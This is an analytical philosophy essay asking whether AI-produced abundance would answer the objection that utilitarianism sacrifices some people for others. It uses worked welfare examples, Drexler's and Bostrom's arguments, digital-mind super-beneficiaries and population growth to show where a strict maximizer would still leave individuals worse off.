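# Does AI Abundance Answer the Objection That Utilitarianism Sacrifices People?

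## The objection that utilitarianism sacrifices some people for others

Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the greatest total welfare. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick developed it in England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and it remains one of the main theories in moral philosophy. Critics say that it wrongly imposes losses on some people whenever others gain more in total. The best-known versions of this sacrifice objection come from the American philosophers John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

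Some writers on advanced AI suggest in reply that if AI makes the world rich enough, everyone can gain at once, so nobody has to lose for the sake of total well-being. Whether this reply works depends on the version of the objection, because critics mean different things by it.

### Welfare, sums and Pareto improvements

Suppose six people have 20 units of welfare each. A policy would take 10 units from one of them, Ruth, and give 3 to each of the other five. Ruth would fall to 10, the others would rise to 23, and the total would go from 120 to 125. If the only alternative is to leave things as they are, a utilitarian has to favor the policy.

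Welfare, also called well-being or utility, is what is good for a person, as distinct from what is good for the world at large. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or a longer list of goods. Welfare differs from money, since the same sum can benefit two people by different amounts. A thousand dollars might add 8 units of welfare to Ruth's life if she is ill and needs medicine, but only 2 to the life of Omar, her healthy neighbor and one of the five. No instrument measures such units, but utilitarianism needs something like them to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

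Suppose a choice affects only Ruth and Omar. One option leaves both at 20 units of welfare, and the other leaves Ruth at 15 and Omar at 27. A utilitarian chooses the second because its total is 42 rather than 40, and a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. Rawls observes that a classical utilitarian turns to equality only to break a tie, which would happen here if Omar were at 25 instead of 27. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, the classical theory also takes the total view, on which adding new people with good lives raises the sum, so three people at 15 (45 in total) are better than two at 20.

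A maximizer is a person, institution or AI system that always picks the option with the greatest sum of well-being. Few utilitarians advise anyone to calculate constantly. They mostly recommend following ordinary rules, such as being honest and keeping promises, and use the sum only as the standard of what is right.

Much of the utilitarian case for redistribution rests on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. If, for illustration, a person's welfare is the square root of her wealth in thousands of dollars, then Omar, with $100,000, has 10 units and Ruth, with $9,000, has 3. Moving $7,000 from Omar to Ruth lowers his welfare to about 9.64 and raises hers to 4, so the total rises from 13 to about 13.64 even though total wealth is unchanged. The figures in the case of the six people already measure welfare, so they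 include this effect. One cannot discount Ruth's 10 units in that case a second time because she was rich.

The transfer raised the total but left Omar worse off. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, compared with a stated baseline. If Ruth and Omar start at 20 each, a move to 24 for Ruth and 22 for Omar is a Pareto improvement, but a move to 15 for Ruth and 30 for Omar is not, because a gain to Omar of any size doesn't cancel Ruth's loss.

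The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Suppose that Ruth and Omar, in that order, can have (20, 20), (24, 22), (15, 30) or (30, 12). All of these outcomes are on the frontier except (20, 20), which is worse for both of them than (24, 22). Economists call frontier outcomes efficient, but an efficient outcome need not be a good one. Rawls points out that an outcome in which one person has everything can be efficient, and so can serfdom, if every serious reform of it would make the landowners worse off. A move to the frontier also need not be a Pareto improvement. For example, going from (20, 20) to (15, 30) makes Ruth worse off.

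### Rawls: a rule for one life applied to many

Rawls starts from the idea, which few people would dispute, that a person may accept a loss now for a greater gain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) gives the example of a visit to the dentist. Similarly, Ruth might sensibly give up 10 units of welfare this year to have 15 more next year.

Rawls argues that the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society. On the utilitarian view, society's welfare is made up of its members' satisfactions, much as a person's welfare is made up of her satisfactions at different moments of her life. Society may therefore trade one member's loss for the gains of others, just as Ruth trades this year for next. The extension relies on an imagined spectator who is impartial and perfectly sympathetic, and who feels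 everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own. To this spectator, Ruth's loss and her neighbors' gains are like the bad and good days of a single life, and 15 outweighs 10.

Rawls thinks the extension is a mistake. He argues that the right principle for governing a thing depends on what kind of thing it is, and a society consists of distinct persons with separate aims. He concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." The underlying idea, which philosophers call the separateness of persons, is that one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss, because they live different lives.

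Rawls's objection is about the major institutions of a society and the life prospects they give people, and he sets aside the sacrifices a society asks of its members in an emergency. To fit his argument, Ruth's 10 units should stand for something lasting, such as lower expectations over her whole life. Rawls calls it "surely an extreme demand" to ask the less fortunate to accept that merely because others gain more. He allows that in a reasonably advanced society the greatest sum will seldom require violating the liberty of a few, but he objects that the utilitarian has no reason in principle against doing so.

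Not every utilitarian reasons the way Rawls describes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out, a utilitarian can start from the claim that it is rational to maximize benefits wherever they fall, and treat prudence as the special case involving only one person. This reasoning doesn't depend on treating different people as one person. To answer it, a critic has to defend the plainer claim that gains can make up for losses within a life but not across lives.

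### Nozick: nobody enjoys the total

Nozick, a libertarian who taught at Harvard, begins with nearly the same observation, that each of us sometimes accepts a sacrifice for a greater benefit. He denies that some people must therefore make sacrifices for the overall social good, because no "social entity" exists that could make the sacrifice and then enjoy the benefit. A society is made up of separate people, each with their own life. Using one of them for the benefit of others, he writes, only "uses him and benefits the others."

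Ruth has lost 10 units under the policy and each of the other five has gained 3, so the total has risen by 5. Nobody has those 5 units, which are only the sum of the six people's gains and losses.

This objection is different from the worry about adding many small gains together. No single neighbor gains as much as Ruth loses, and some critics find that especially troubling. Chappell and Meissner discuss this worry through an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which rescuing a man named Jones from an hour of severe pain means interrupting a football broadcast that a great many people are enjoying. Most readers want to rescue Jones, however large the audience. If Ruth's policy instead gave all 15 units to Omar, he would gain more than she loses, and the worry about small gains would disappear. Nozick's objection would remain, because Ruth would still get nothing back.

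Nozick also draws a stricter conclusion than Rawls does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims in his remark that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others". The first is that the neighbors' gains do not justify imposing a loss on Ruth. The second, stronger claim is that whoever imposes the loss wrongs her. Nozick means both, and he treats rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person no matter how much good it would do.

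Rawls asks instead which principles people would agree to if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society. These principles can also leave some people with less. Suppose Ruth starts with 60 units and each of the others with 5. Institutions that leave her with 50 and each of the others with 8 could well satisfy Rawls, who accepts inequalities only where they improve the prospects of the worst off. (He measures prospects by such things as income and opportunity rather than by welfare, but the contrast would still hold if the units measured those things.) Nozick would reject the same institutions if they took from Ruth what was rightfully hers.

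### Three complaints in one word

The word "sacrifice" covers three complaints: that Ruth ends up worse off, that she gets less than a fair alternative would give her, and that other people treat her as a means. Critics often fail to distinguish them. An answer to one need not answer the others, and small changes to the case can make one complaint apply without the others.

Ruth had 20 units before the policy and now has 10, so she is worse off, if that is the right baseline. When the gains are large enough, the people who gained can compensate her. If each of the five gives up 2 units and all 10 go to Ruth, she is back at 20, the others have 21 each, the total is still 125, and nobody is worse off than before the policy.

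Ruth may still feel unfairly treated, because the policy created 5 units of new welfare and she received none of it. Her grievance can grow as the world gets richer. Consider two more generous policies. The first would leave Ruth at 21 and the other five people at 30, for a total of 171. The second would leave all six at 28, for a total of 168. Both are Pareto improvements on everyone having 20. The utilitarian chooses the first because its total is larger, so Ruth gains a unit but has 7 fewer than she would have had under the equal policy. Rawls notes that, starting from equality, there are "indefinitely many ways in which all may be advantaged", so a theory of justice has to say how to choose among them. His own test is how well off the worst-off position is, which favors the equal policy because 28 is better than 21. Someone who gives no special weight to the worst off may think that Ruth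 has no complaint. Pointing to her gain does not settle this dispute about what fairness requires.

A person can also lose without getting less than her fair share. Suppose Ruth is a landowner with 40 units and the five are serfs on her land with 5 each. If they are freed, she loses 10 and each of them gains 3. She is worse off, but it is hard to believe that a fair alternative would have let her keep her serfs.

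The complaint about means comes from Immanuel Kant, who held in 1785 that we must never treat humanity merely as a means. Using people is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of customers and waiters, who use each other to get food and tips. The wrong lies in *merely* using someone, and philosophers disagree about when that happens. They first have to settle what counts as using a person at all. On one account, an agent uses another person only if she does something to him in pursuit of an end and intends his presence or participation to help achieve it, so a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers does not use the bystanders he foresees harming.

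This distinction separates two versions of Ruth's case. In one, officials force her to work unpaid for her neighbors, and her labor produces their gains. In the other, officials build a road that shortens the neighbors' journeys, and the noise ruins Ruth's sleep. The road would have been just as useful if she had lived somewhere else. The officials use Ruth only in the first version, but in both she loses 10 and five neighbors gain 3 each, so a utilitarian who looks only at these effects on welfare has no reason to prefer one version to the other.

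People can also use Ruth and leave her better off. Suppose doctors enroll her in a drug trial without telling her, the drug works, and she rises from 20 to 25. Kant's own example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. Kant stresses that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to being treated this way. Ruth had no chance to agree to the trial either.

The complaints are easy to confuse partly because Rawls and Nozick both use Kant's language but mean different things by it. For Rawls, to regard people as means is to be ready to lower the prospects of those who already have less so that others can have more. On that reading, the complaint is largely about how much each person has, and a fairer distribution would answer much of it. Nozick is concerned with what people do to Ruth. A fairer distribution does not satisfy him, because he thinks that imposing losses on someone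 to bring about a better distribution is itself a way of using her.

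## The argument that AI wealth makes sacrifice unnecessary

Philosophers considered how abundance would affect morality long before anyone expected AI to produce it. In *Justice and Property*, an excerpt from the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that rules of justice exist because people care more about themselves and their friends than about strangers, and because nature does not provide enough of what they want. He thought the rules would become useless if either fact changed completely, for example if there were "the perfect abundance of every thing."

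Hume used "justice" in a fairly narrow sense, for the rules that protect property, let owners transfer it by consent, and hold people to their promises. He thought people need these rules because others can carry off their possessions and use them, and there are too few possessions to satisfy everyone. Nobody can take away Ruth's peace of mind, he reasoned, and anyone who injured her body would gain nothing by it. The second claim needs qualifying, since slaveholders gain a great deal from other people's bodies. But if bread were as free as air, Ruth would have no reason to steal Omar's loaf, and nobody would need a law against it.

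Later philosophers have doubted that plenty would end conflict. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, imagines Cornucopia, a land of material abundance with three religious groups. One group's faith requires a certain place of worship and is indifferent to a second. Another's requires the second and forbids the first. The third group believes that no place of worship should stand. Free stone and labor would not settle their disagreement, so they would still need rules to decide peacefully what gets built. Tebble also cites Jonathan Harrison's point that if people were sometimes malevolent, they would need rules to protect them from one another however rich they were.

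Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, reaches a similar result by asking what must be true for questions of justice to arise. He finds that either competing interests or conflicting judgments are enough. Two people who both want a bridge over the river may disagree irreconcilably about how to build it, and they then need a fair way to proceed. Estlund is mainly interested in morally perfect people, not rich ones, but his point applies to wealth too. More goods can remove some competition between interests, but they don't resolve conflicting judgments. He also warns that "the charms of mutual advantage can be deceptive", because an arrangement can be just without benefiting everyone, as when freeing serfs leaves their landowner worse off.

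Hume's claim therefore holds, at best, for conflicts over things people can produce more of. The same limit applies to the modern arguments from AI.

### Drexler's thousandfold case

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out the best-known of these arguments in a 2018 talk in London and again in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He asks why rivals such as states or companies would cooperate once AI is about to make them far richer. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. This is weaker than a Pareto improvement, which leaves no one worse off.

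Suppose Ruth and Omar each hold half of a stock of 1 unit of resources. If the stock is fixed, whatever one gains, the other loses. If it grows to 1.5, both can gain, but if Omar takes 90% of it, Ruth has only 0.15 left, less than a third of what she had. If it grows to 1,000 and Omar takes 90%, Ruth has 100, which is 200 times her original holding. She would do much worse if Omar respected her original 0.5 and kept all the growth.

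Drexler measures the value of these holdings by their logarithm. This is a common way to represent diminishing marginal utility, and it means that every doubling adds the same amount of welfare, however rich the person already is. Someone who goes from 0.5 units of resources to *x* units gains ln(*x*/0.5) units of welfare, which gives these figures:

| Total stock | Gain to each from an even split | Gain to someone who takes 90% | Gain to the person left with 10% |
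|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

In every row, Omar gets 0.59 more by taking 90% than by sharing equally, because a 90% share is always 1.8 times a 50% share and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59. That is all he can gain from the fixed stock, but with the stock of 1,000 it adds less than a tenth to the 6.91 he would get by sharing.

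So with logarithmic utility, Omar gains exactly as much from greed in the rich world as in the poor one, but he risks more in the rich one. Drexler argues that a party who tries to grab nearly everything invites a fight. Suppose a failed grab leaves Omar with the 0.5 he started with. With the fixed stock, he loses nothing by trying. With the stock of 1,000, he gives up a certain utility of 6.91 for a chance at 7.50. That is worth it only if he succeeds more than about 92% of the time. This is a good argument for sharing, but it applies only if Omar has something to fear from Ruth.

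Drexler himself doubts that logarithmic utility describes people's preferences well over such large increases in wealth. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he compares a choice between $100,000 and $200,000 a year with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two doublings as equal, but he thinks most people who now live on $100,000 would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on how wealthy a person is when choosing, and that his argument works only if people face a single jump to great wealth rather than a series of small steps.

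The argument can show that the larger share is nearly worthless only if it also assumes that welfare levels off faster than the logarithm does. Suppose, for example, that a person whose holdings grow *x*-fold gains 1 − 1/*x* in welfare, which can never exceed 1. Taking 90% instead of half then gives Omar 0.44 more welfare on the fixed stock, but only about 0.0004 more on the stock of 1,000.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives one reason to think this assumption is realistic and one reason to doubt it. In his model, each good can add only a limited amount of welfare, since a person can enjoy only so many apples, or so many repeats of the same violin performance, in a day. But each newly invented good adds welfare of its own. The assumption therefore looks safer for the goods that exist today than for whatever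 AI may invent.

Drexler's footnote also concerns how a fortune looks to someone who doesn't have one yet. That is the right perspective for negotiators, who have to decide before they get the money. But a maximizer would count the welfare Omar actually gets from his second $100 million, which could be more than he expects today.

### A small share of an enormous economy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, rely on generosity, whereas Drexler relies on fear of conflict. They assume, without arguing for it, that machines will far surpass human intelligence, and ask which policies this would make more attractive, whatever a person's politics. In a passage headed "Cornucopia", they suppose the economy has grown so much that 5% of it would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services.

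Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion a year, which would be 5% of a world economy of about $6,000 trillion. In 2017 the world economy was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. It would have to grow roughly 75-fold on the first measure or 50-fold on the second, which is about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, so six doublings at that pace would take some 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that once machines match human minds, the economy could double every year or even every month.

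The factor of 50 to 75 depends on the assumption that the rich will give only 5%. The $304 trillion is about two to four times the world economy of 2017. If the rich gave a larger share, the world could afford the payment much sooner.

The passage leads to an idea that Bostrom and colleagues call epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. If a poor state gives 0.1% of its income to foreigners, it does little more good than if it gives nothing. A rich enough state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1%, and raising the share to 10% might add much less. In such a world, they argue, it is most important to minimize the chance that generosity is zero. They give the example of a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. This planner allows factory farming while the country is poor and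 discourages it once the country is rich enough, whereas a planner who doesn't care about animals at all never discourages it.

The idea applies only to values that a small share of resources can satisfy and that people oppose, if at all, only because of the resources they require. The believers in Tebble's Cornucopia who want no places of worship object for reasons unrelated to resources. The idea also requires powerful actors to care at least a little about the people who would otherwise go without. An actor with a single goal gives to others only when doing so serves that goal, so a maximizer is not necessarily epsilon-magnanimous.

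### What AI companies promise

Heads of AI companies also speak of gains for everyone, although their wording is usually more careful than the headlines. In April 2026, Sam Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026), on behalf of OpenAI, which he runs, that "we want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." He added that a good outcome is not guaranteed and that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can take part. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity that AI creates. People can have that opportunity and still not get a share, and those who do get one can still lose more than it is worth in other ways. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) uses "abundance" differently, to mean more capable AI for more people at a lower cost.

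Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, predicts "radical abundance" after a turbulent transition of about a decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), Hassabis also argues that people will then no longer feel trapped in a zero-sum game, an idea close to Hume's and Drexler's. The boldest wording is in an essay from the investment firm Khosla Ventures, which predicts that "everyone will be better off than in a world without it", provided that society handles the shift correctly. The essay compares the future with a world that never gets AI, whereas Drexler compares it with the present, so the same person could be better off by only one of these measures.

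All of these people have a commercial interest in hopeful forecasts. They are also mostly stating an aim to benefit everyone, which is not evidence that everyone will benefit.

### The argument in numbered premises

Few authors state the whole argument. Put together, the pieces make this:

1. Advanced AI will make resources grow enormously.
2. At least one available outcome will then leave everyone better off.
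3. A maximizer would choose such an outcome.
4. The gains in that outcome would be real gains in everything that matters to people, and not only in wealth.
5. So a maximizer would sacrifice no one, and the sacrifice objection is moot.

The company leaders mostly assert the first premise and hope the second is true. If the first is true, Drexler's thousandfold case and Bostrom and colleagues' arithmetic support the second.

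The third premise has much less support. Drexler writes about rivals who want as much as they can safely get, and Bostrom and colleagues write about powerful actors who are at least slightly generous. Neither description fits a maximizer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom come closer to addressing one in other work, where they propose a compromise between humans and digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into welfare.

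Drexler doubts part of the fourth premise. He concedes that the desire for status limits how far everyone's goals can align and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". Neither he nor Bostrom and colleagues use their arguments to defend utilitarianism. Hume's argument has the most similar form, but its conclusion is that abundance would make justice useless.

### Can resources grow that much?

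Experts disagree about how fast AI could make the economy grow. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online articles, most economists expect a few percentage points at best, while people closer to AI development tend to expect much faster growth. The series starts from the idea that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly the economy's physical capital can reproduce itself. That rate can be estimated from government tables of what each industry needs from every other. In an interview about the series from the research organization Forethought, the main result is that the economy would double roughly every year. At that rate it would grow 75-fold in a little over six years and a thousandfold in ten. But the estimate assumes that labor is free, and skeptics doubt that AI will make it so.

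One reason to doubt this argument is that some jobs may resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) studies an economy with bottleneck tasks. Output can grow without limit only if people or machines do ever more of each bottleneck task, or if doing a little more of it becomes ever more valuable. If an essential physical task cannot be automated, the economy still needs human workers even with unlimited computing power.

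Another reason is diminishing returns, according to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a simple growth model, output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is the stock of inputs that an economy can accumulate, such as machines. Growth can continue at a steady rate if α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows, and if it is higher, growth accelerates without limit. Nobody knows which of these cases would describe an AI-run economy.

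*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, found that critics who appealed to bottlenecks and physical limits had not shown convincingly how much growth those limits would allow. It also found that explosive growth is far from certain. Most of these doubts concern how fast the economy will grow more than how large it will eventually be. The abundance argument can still hold if growth is delayed, although nearly everyone now alive would miss out if the delay lasted a century.

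Physical limits leave a lot of room for economic growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules) and that about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach Earth in the same time. If energy use rose in proportion to output, an economy 75 times the size of today's would need less than 1% of that sunlight. Drexler's thousandfold economy would need nearly 12%, which is a large share because crops and forests also need sunlight.

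Heat may be the tighter limit. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from fusion or fossil fuels adds to the heat the sun already supplies. The formula Nachtrieb and Smith use implies that 75 times today's energy use from such sources would warm Earth by a little less than 1°C, on top of any greenhouse effect, and a thousand times today's use would warm it by about 10°C. The warming would be smaller if the economy used less energy for each dollar of output, or if much of the industry moved into space.

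Nachtrieb and Smith warn that Earth could reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy demand grew by 15% a year. That estimate deserves little weight because it applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand to all energy use from the start, although AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Smith also works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper treats solar power in space as the obvious next step. Nachtrieb and Smith are right that exponential growth soon exhausts any fixed supply, but the abundance argument requires large growth, not endless growth.

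Ecological limits could matter sooner. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", estimated safe limits for things like climate change and water use. They expect efficiency to help less than optimists hope because of the rebound effect, in which factories that need less material for each product tend to make and sell more products. They conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Drexler expects the opposite, because very cheap solar energy could shrink the economy's footprint and pull carbon out of the air.

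The dispute is about whether output can grow much faster than its use of materials and land. The historical record supports O'Neill and colleagues, but it may be a poor guide because no past economy had free labor or nearly free energy. If they are right, the numbers in the cornucopia passage have different implications. Suppose ecological limits held the world economy to five times its 2017 size. Paying everyone $40,000 a year would then take between about half and three-quarters of all output. That may still be a good policy, but the rich would certainly notice the cost, and an argument that began with everyone gaining would have become a case for heavy redistribution.

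GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output, is a poor guide to whether people have more of what they want. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and now have music too, but measured growth eventually falls to 1% as spending shifts to music. So the rate of GDP growth would not by itself show whether the first premise is true.

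Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free, but only after people have moved on to newer ones. Anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, and readers spend their money on new books. People in this economy keep getting better off, but they never stop wanting things that are still scarce.

Some goods will stay scarce however much energy and labor there is, such as the only house on a small bay, an original painting, or a site that two religions hold sacred. Copies will satisfy only some people. Suppose Ruth lives in the house on the bay, and Omar would get more welfare from it than she does. A maximizer that gave it to him would have to make up her loss with other things, and in a rich enough world it could offer her a thousand other houses. Ruth might well accept one. But some people feel that nothing could replace their home or their temple,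 and more of everything else would make little difference to them.

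## Whether a maximizer would choose an outcome in which everyone gains

Contrary to the argument's third premise, a maximizer would not always choose an outcome in which everyone gains, even if one is available. Suppose Ruth and Omar start at 20 units of welfare each and can move either to 24 and 22 or to 15 and 35. The maximizer picks 15 and 35, because the total is 50 rather than 46, and Ruth ends up worse off than she started. The premise sounds right because a maximizer would always make Ruth better off if it could do so without making anyone else worse off, since that would raise the total. Its choice is therefore on the Pareto frontier, but some outcomes on the frontier leave people worse off than they were at the start.

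Whether greater wealth eliminates such cases depends on how much each person benefits from extra resources and whether the maximizer can create new people. In the cases below, *R* is the total stock of resources, and the maximizer can divide it in any way without losing any of it. Gains and losses are measured against what people held before the new wealth arrived.

### Equal people with unequal fortunes

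Suppose Omar holds 90 units of resources and Ruth holds 10, and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their holdings. An extra unit always adds more welfare when it goes to the poorer person, so the maximizer divides the total, *R*, equally. If *R* stays at 100, Omar drops from 90 to 50. He breaks even when *R* reaches 180, and above that, both gain.

When *R* is between 100 and 180, the maximizer turns down outcomes that would benefit both. At *R* = 150, for example, it could give Omar 100 and Ruth 50. Both would be richer than before, and their welfare would total about 8.52. But giving each of them 75 would bring the total to about 8.63, so the maximizer chooses the equal split, and Omar loses 15 units of resources.

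In this small example, everyone gains before the economy doubles. Real fortunes are far less equal. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025, in 56 markets that UBS believes hold over 92% of the world's wealth. The world total is therefore at most about $563 trillion, or $68,000 for each of 8.3 billion people. According to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026), the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put the largest fortune, Elon Musk's, above $900 billion in early December 2026. World wealth would have to grow about 13 million-fold for an equal share to exceed that.

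The factor changes with the stock market. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, reports that Musk's fortune peaked at $1.32 trillion in June and fell to $684 billion in August, which would put the factor between 10 million and nearly 20 million. Growth on that scale could hardly happen on Earth, because at today's ratio of energy use to wealth, it would take about 1,500 times the sunlight that reaches the planet.

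Most people would gain after far less growth. Fifteenfold growth would raise the equal share to about $1 million, and 98.5% of adults in UBS's markets have less than that now. After thousandfold growth, the share would be $68 million. The 3,302 billionaires UBS counts would still lose, but nearly everyone else would be much richer. So a maximizer dividing wealth among people like us could meet Drexler's looser standard, under which almost everyone gains and almost no one loses, long before it produced a Pareto improvement.

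The maximizer would divide wealth equally on any curve of diminishing returns that everyone shares, but how much welfare the billionaire loses depends heavily on the curve. On the logarithmic curve, falling from $900 billion to $68 million is as bad as falling from $68,000 to about $5, which is hard to believe. If welfare stops rising at some level below $68 million, the richest person loses money but no welfare, and thousandfold growth is enough to leave nobody worse off. The abundance argument is most convincing here. Even if it fails, the people made worse off are billionaires, and not everyone will regard them as victims.

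Abundance could also make a maximizer more willing to take from the rich. Today, utilitarians usually reject a fully equal division because people might work and invest less if they could not keep the proceeds. That reason is much weaker once machines do the work.

### Beings that get more from the same resources

People also differ in how much they benefit from what they have. Suppose Ruth and Omar hold 50 units each, and Ruth's welfare is ln *x* as before, but Omar's is 99 ln *x*. When their holdings are equal, an extra unit does 99 times as much good for Omar as it would for Ruth. The maximizer therefore gives him 99 units for every unit it gives her, because only then would the next unit do as much good for one as for the other.

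Ruth ends up with 1% of *R*. If *R* stays at 100, her holdings fall from 50 to 1. If *R* grows tenfold to 1,000, she has 10. She breaks even only when *R* reaches 5,000, fifty times the original total.

The maximizer could easily spare her before then. At *R* = 1,000, it could let her keep her 50 and still leave Omar with 950, 19 times what he had. But moving 40 of her units to him lowers her welfare by 1.6 units and raises his by 4.1, so the maximizer moves them. The same rule would work against someone with a chronic illness who gets less out of every purchase. That person starts with less welfare than a healthy person and would also be given fewer resources.

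As far as anyone knows, no human is 99 times as efficient as another in this sense, but machines might be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider conscious computer programs that could get far more welfare from resources than humans can. They call these programs super-beneficiaries. The idea comes from Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom avoid his term because they think it could offend the beings it describes.

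If Omar were a super-beneficiary a million times as efficient as Ruth, she would get about a millionth of *R* and would gain only after *R* grew about 500,000-fold. As long as welfare follows these logarithmic curves, some finite amount of growth is enough for Ruth to gain, however efficient Omar is.

That guarantee disappears if one being's returns never diminish. Suppose a digital mind gets 0.1 units of welfare from every unit of resources, however many it already has, while Ruth's welfare is still ln *x*. An extra unit adds roughly 1/*x* to Ruth's welfare, which is more than 0.1 until she has 10 units. A maximizer therefore gives Ruth 10 units and the digital mind the rest, whether *R* is a hundred or a hundred trillion. If she had 50 units before, she ends up worse off however much *R* grows.

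Letting Ruth keep all 50 would lower the digital mind's welfare by 4 units and raise hers by 1.6, so total welfare would fall by 2.4. If *R* is a million, total welfare is about 100,000, and the loss is about 0.0024% of it. The maximizer still refuses, because it rejects any option that lowers the total.

Shulman and Bostrom give some reasons to think such returns are possible. A digital mind could spend its wealth on faster hardware. With twice the computing power, it might live through nearly twice as much experience in a calendar year, though further speed would become more expensive as the technology neared its limits. Engineers might also build minds that never get bored. Human pleasures fade with repetition because evolution shaped them to help us reproduce rather than to make us happy.

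An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts that this would work so well. A mind that never tired of one pleasure might do nothing else, and on some theories of welfare a good life needs a balance of different goods. The commentary also questions whether one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, since nobody has a good way to compare them.

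A maximizer that shared such doubts would treat Ruth somewhat better. Suppose it maximizes expected welfare and thinks the digital mind has an even chance of feeling anything. Each unit given to that mind then has an expected value of 0.05, and Ruth gets 20 units instead of 10. She would keep her original 50 only if the maximizer put the chance at 20% or less. Doubt raises her allotment, but the allotment still doesn't grow with *R*.

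### When a maximizer can create new people

Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times as large. On the total view, a large enough number of ordinary lives has the same effect as a utility monster.

Imagine ten people who share 100 units of resources, 10 each. Welfare is again ln *x*, and a life with 1 unit is neutral, meaning that it adds nothing to the total. The maximizer can now create people as well as divide resources. If *N* people share *R* equally, total welfare is *N* ln(*R*/*N*). To make this as large as possible, the maximizer looks for the standard of living that yields the most welfare per unit of resources:

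| Resources per person | Welfare per person | Welfare per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximizer does best by giving each person *e* units, about 2.72, for every *R*, so it turns all growth into additional people. With 100 units, it chooses about 37 people. With 100,000 units, it chooses about 36,800, and each still gets 2.72. Although resources have grown a thousandfold, the original ten people fall from 10 units each to 2.72. They would have had 10,000 each if the population had stayed at ten.

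Ruth is one of the ten. If the maximizer let her keep her 10 units, she would have 2.30 units of welfare. The same resources could support 3.68 people with 1 unit of welfare each. Sparing Ruth lowers total welfare by 1.38 units, and this loss doesn't change as *R* grows. It is about 0.004% of total welfare when *R* is 100,000 and about 0.000004% when *R* is 100 million. Abundance makes the loss a tiny share of the total, but a strict maximizer still won't spare her, because it always chooses the higher total, however small the difference.

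The result doesn't depend on the curve being logarithmic. On any curve with diminishing returns and a neutral level above zero, one standard of living, or a narrow range of them, yields the most welfare per unit, and growth doesn't change it. A different curve could put that standard higher, perhaps above what Ruth had, in which case she would gain. But she would gain only once, and all further growth would again go into more people.

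This has not been much of a concern with humans because their populations grow slowly, but software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom expect that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until some resource ran out, and that competition could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A maximizer would then use the energy for the human only if a month of human life contained at least as much welfare as 120 months of digital life.

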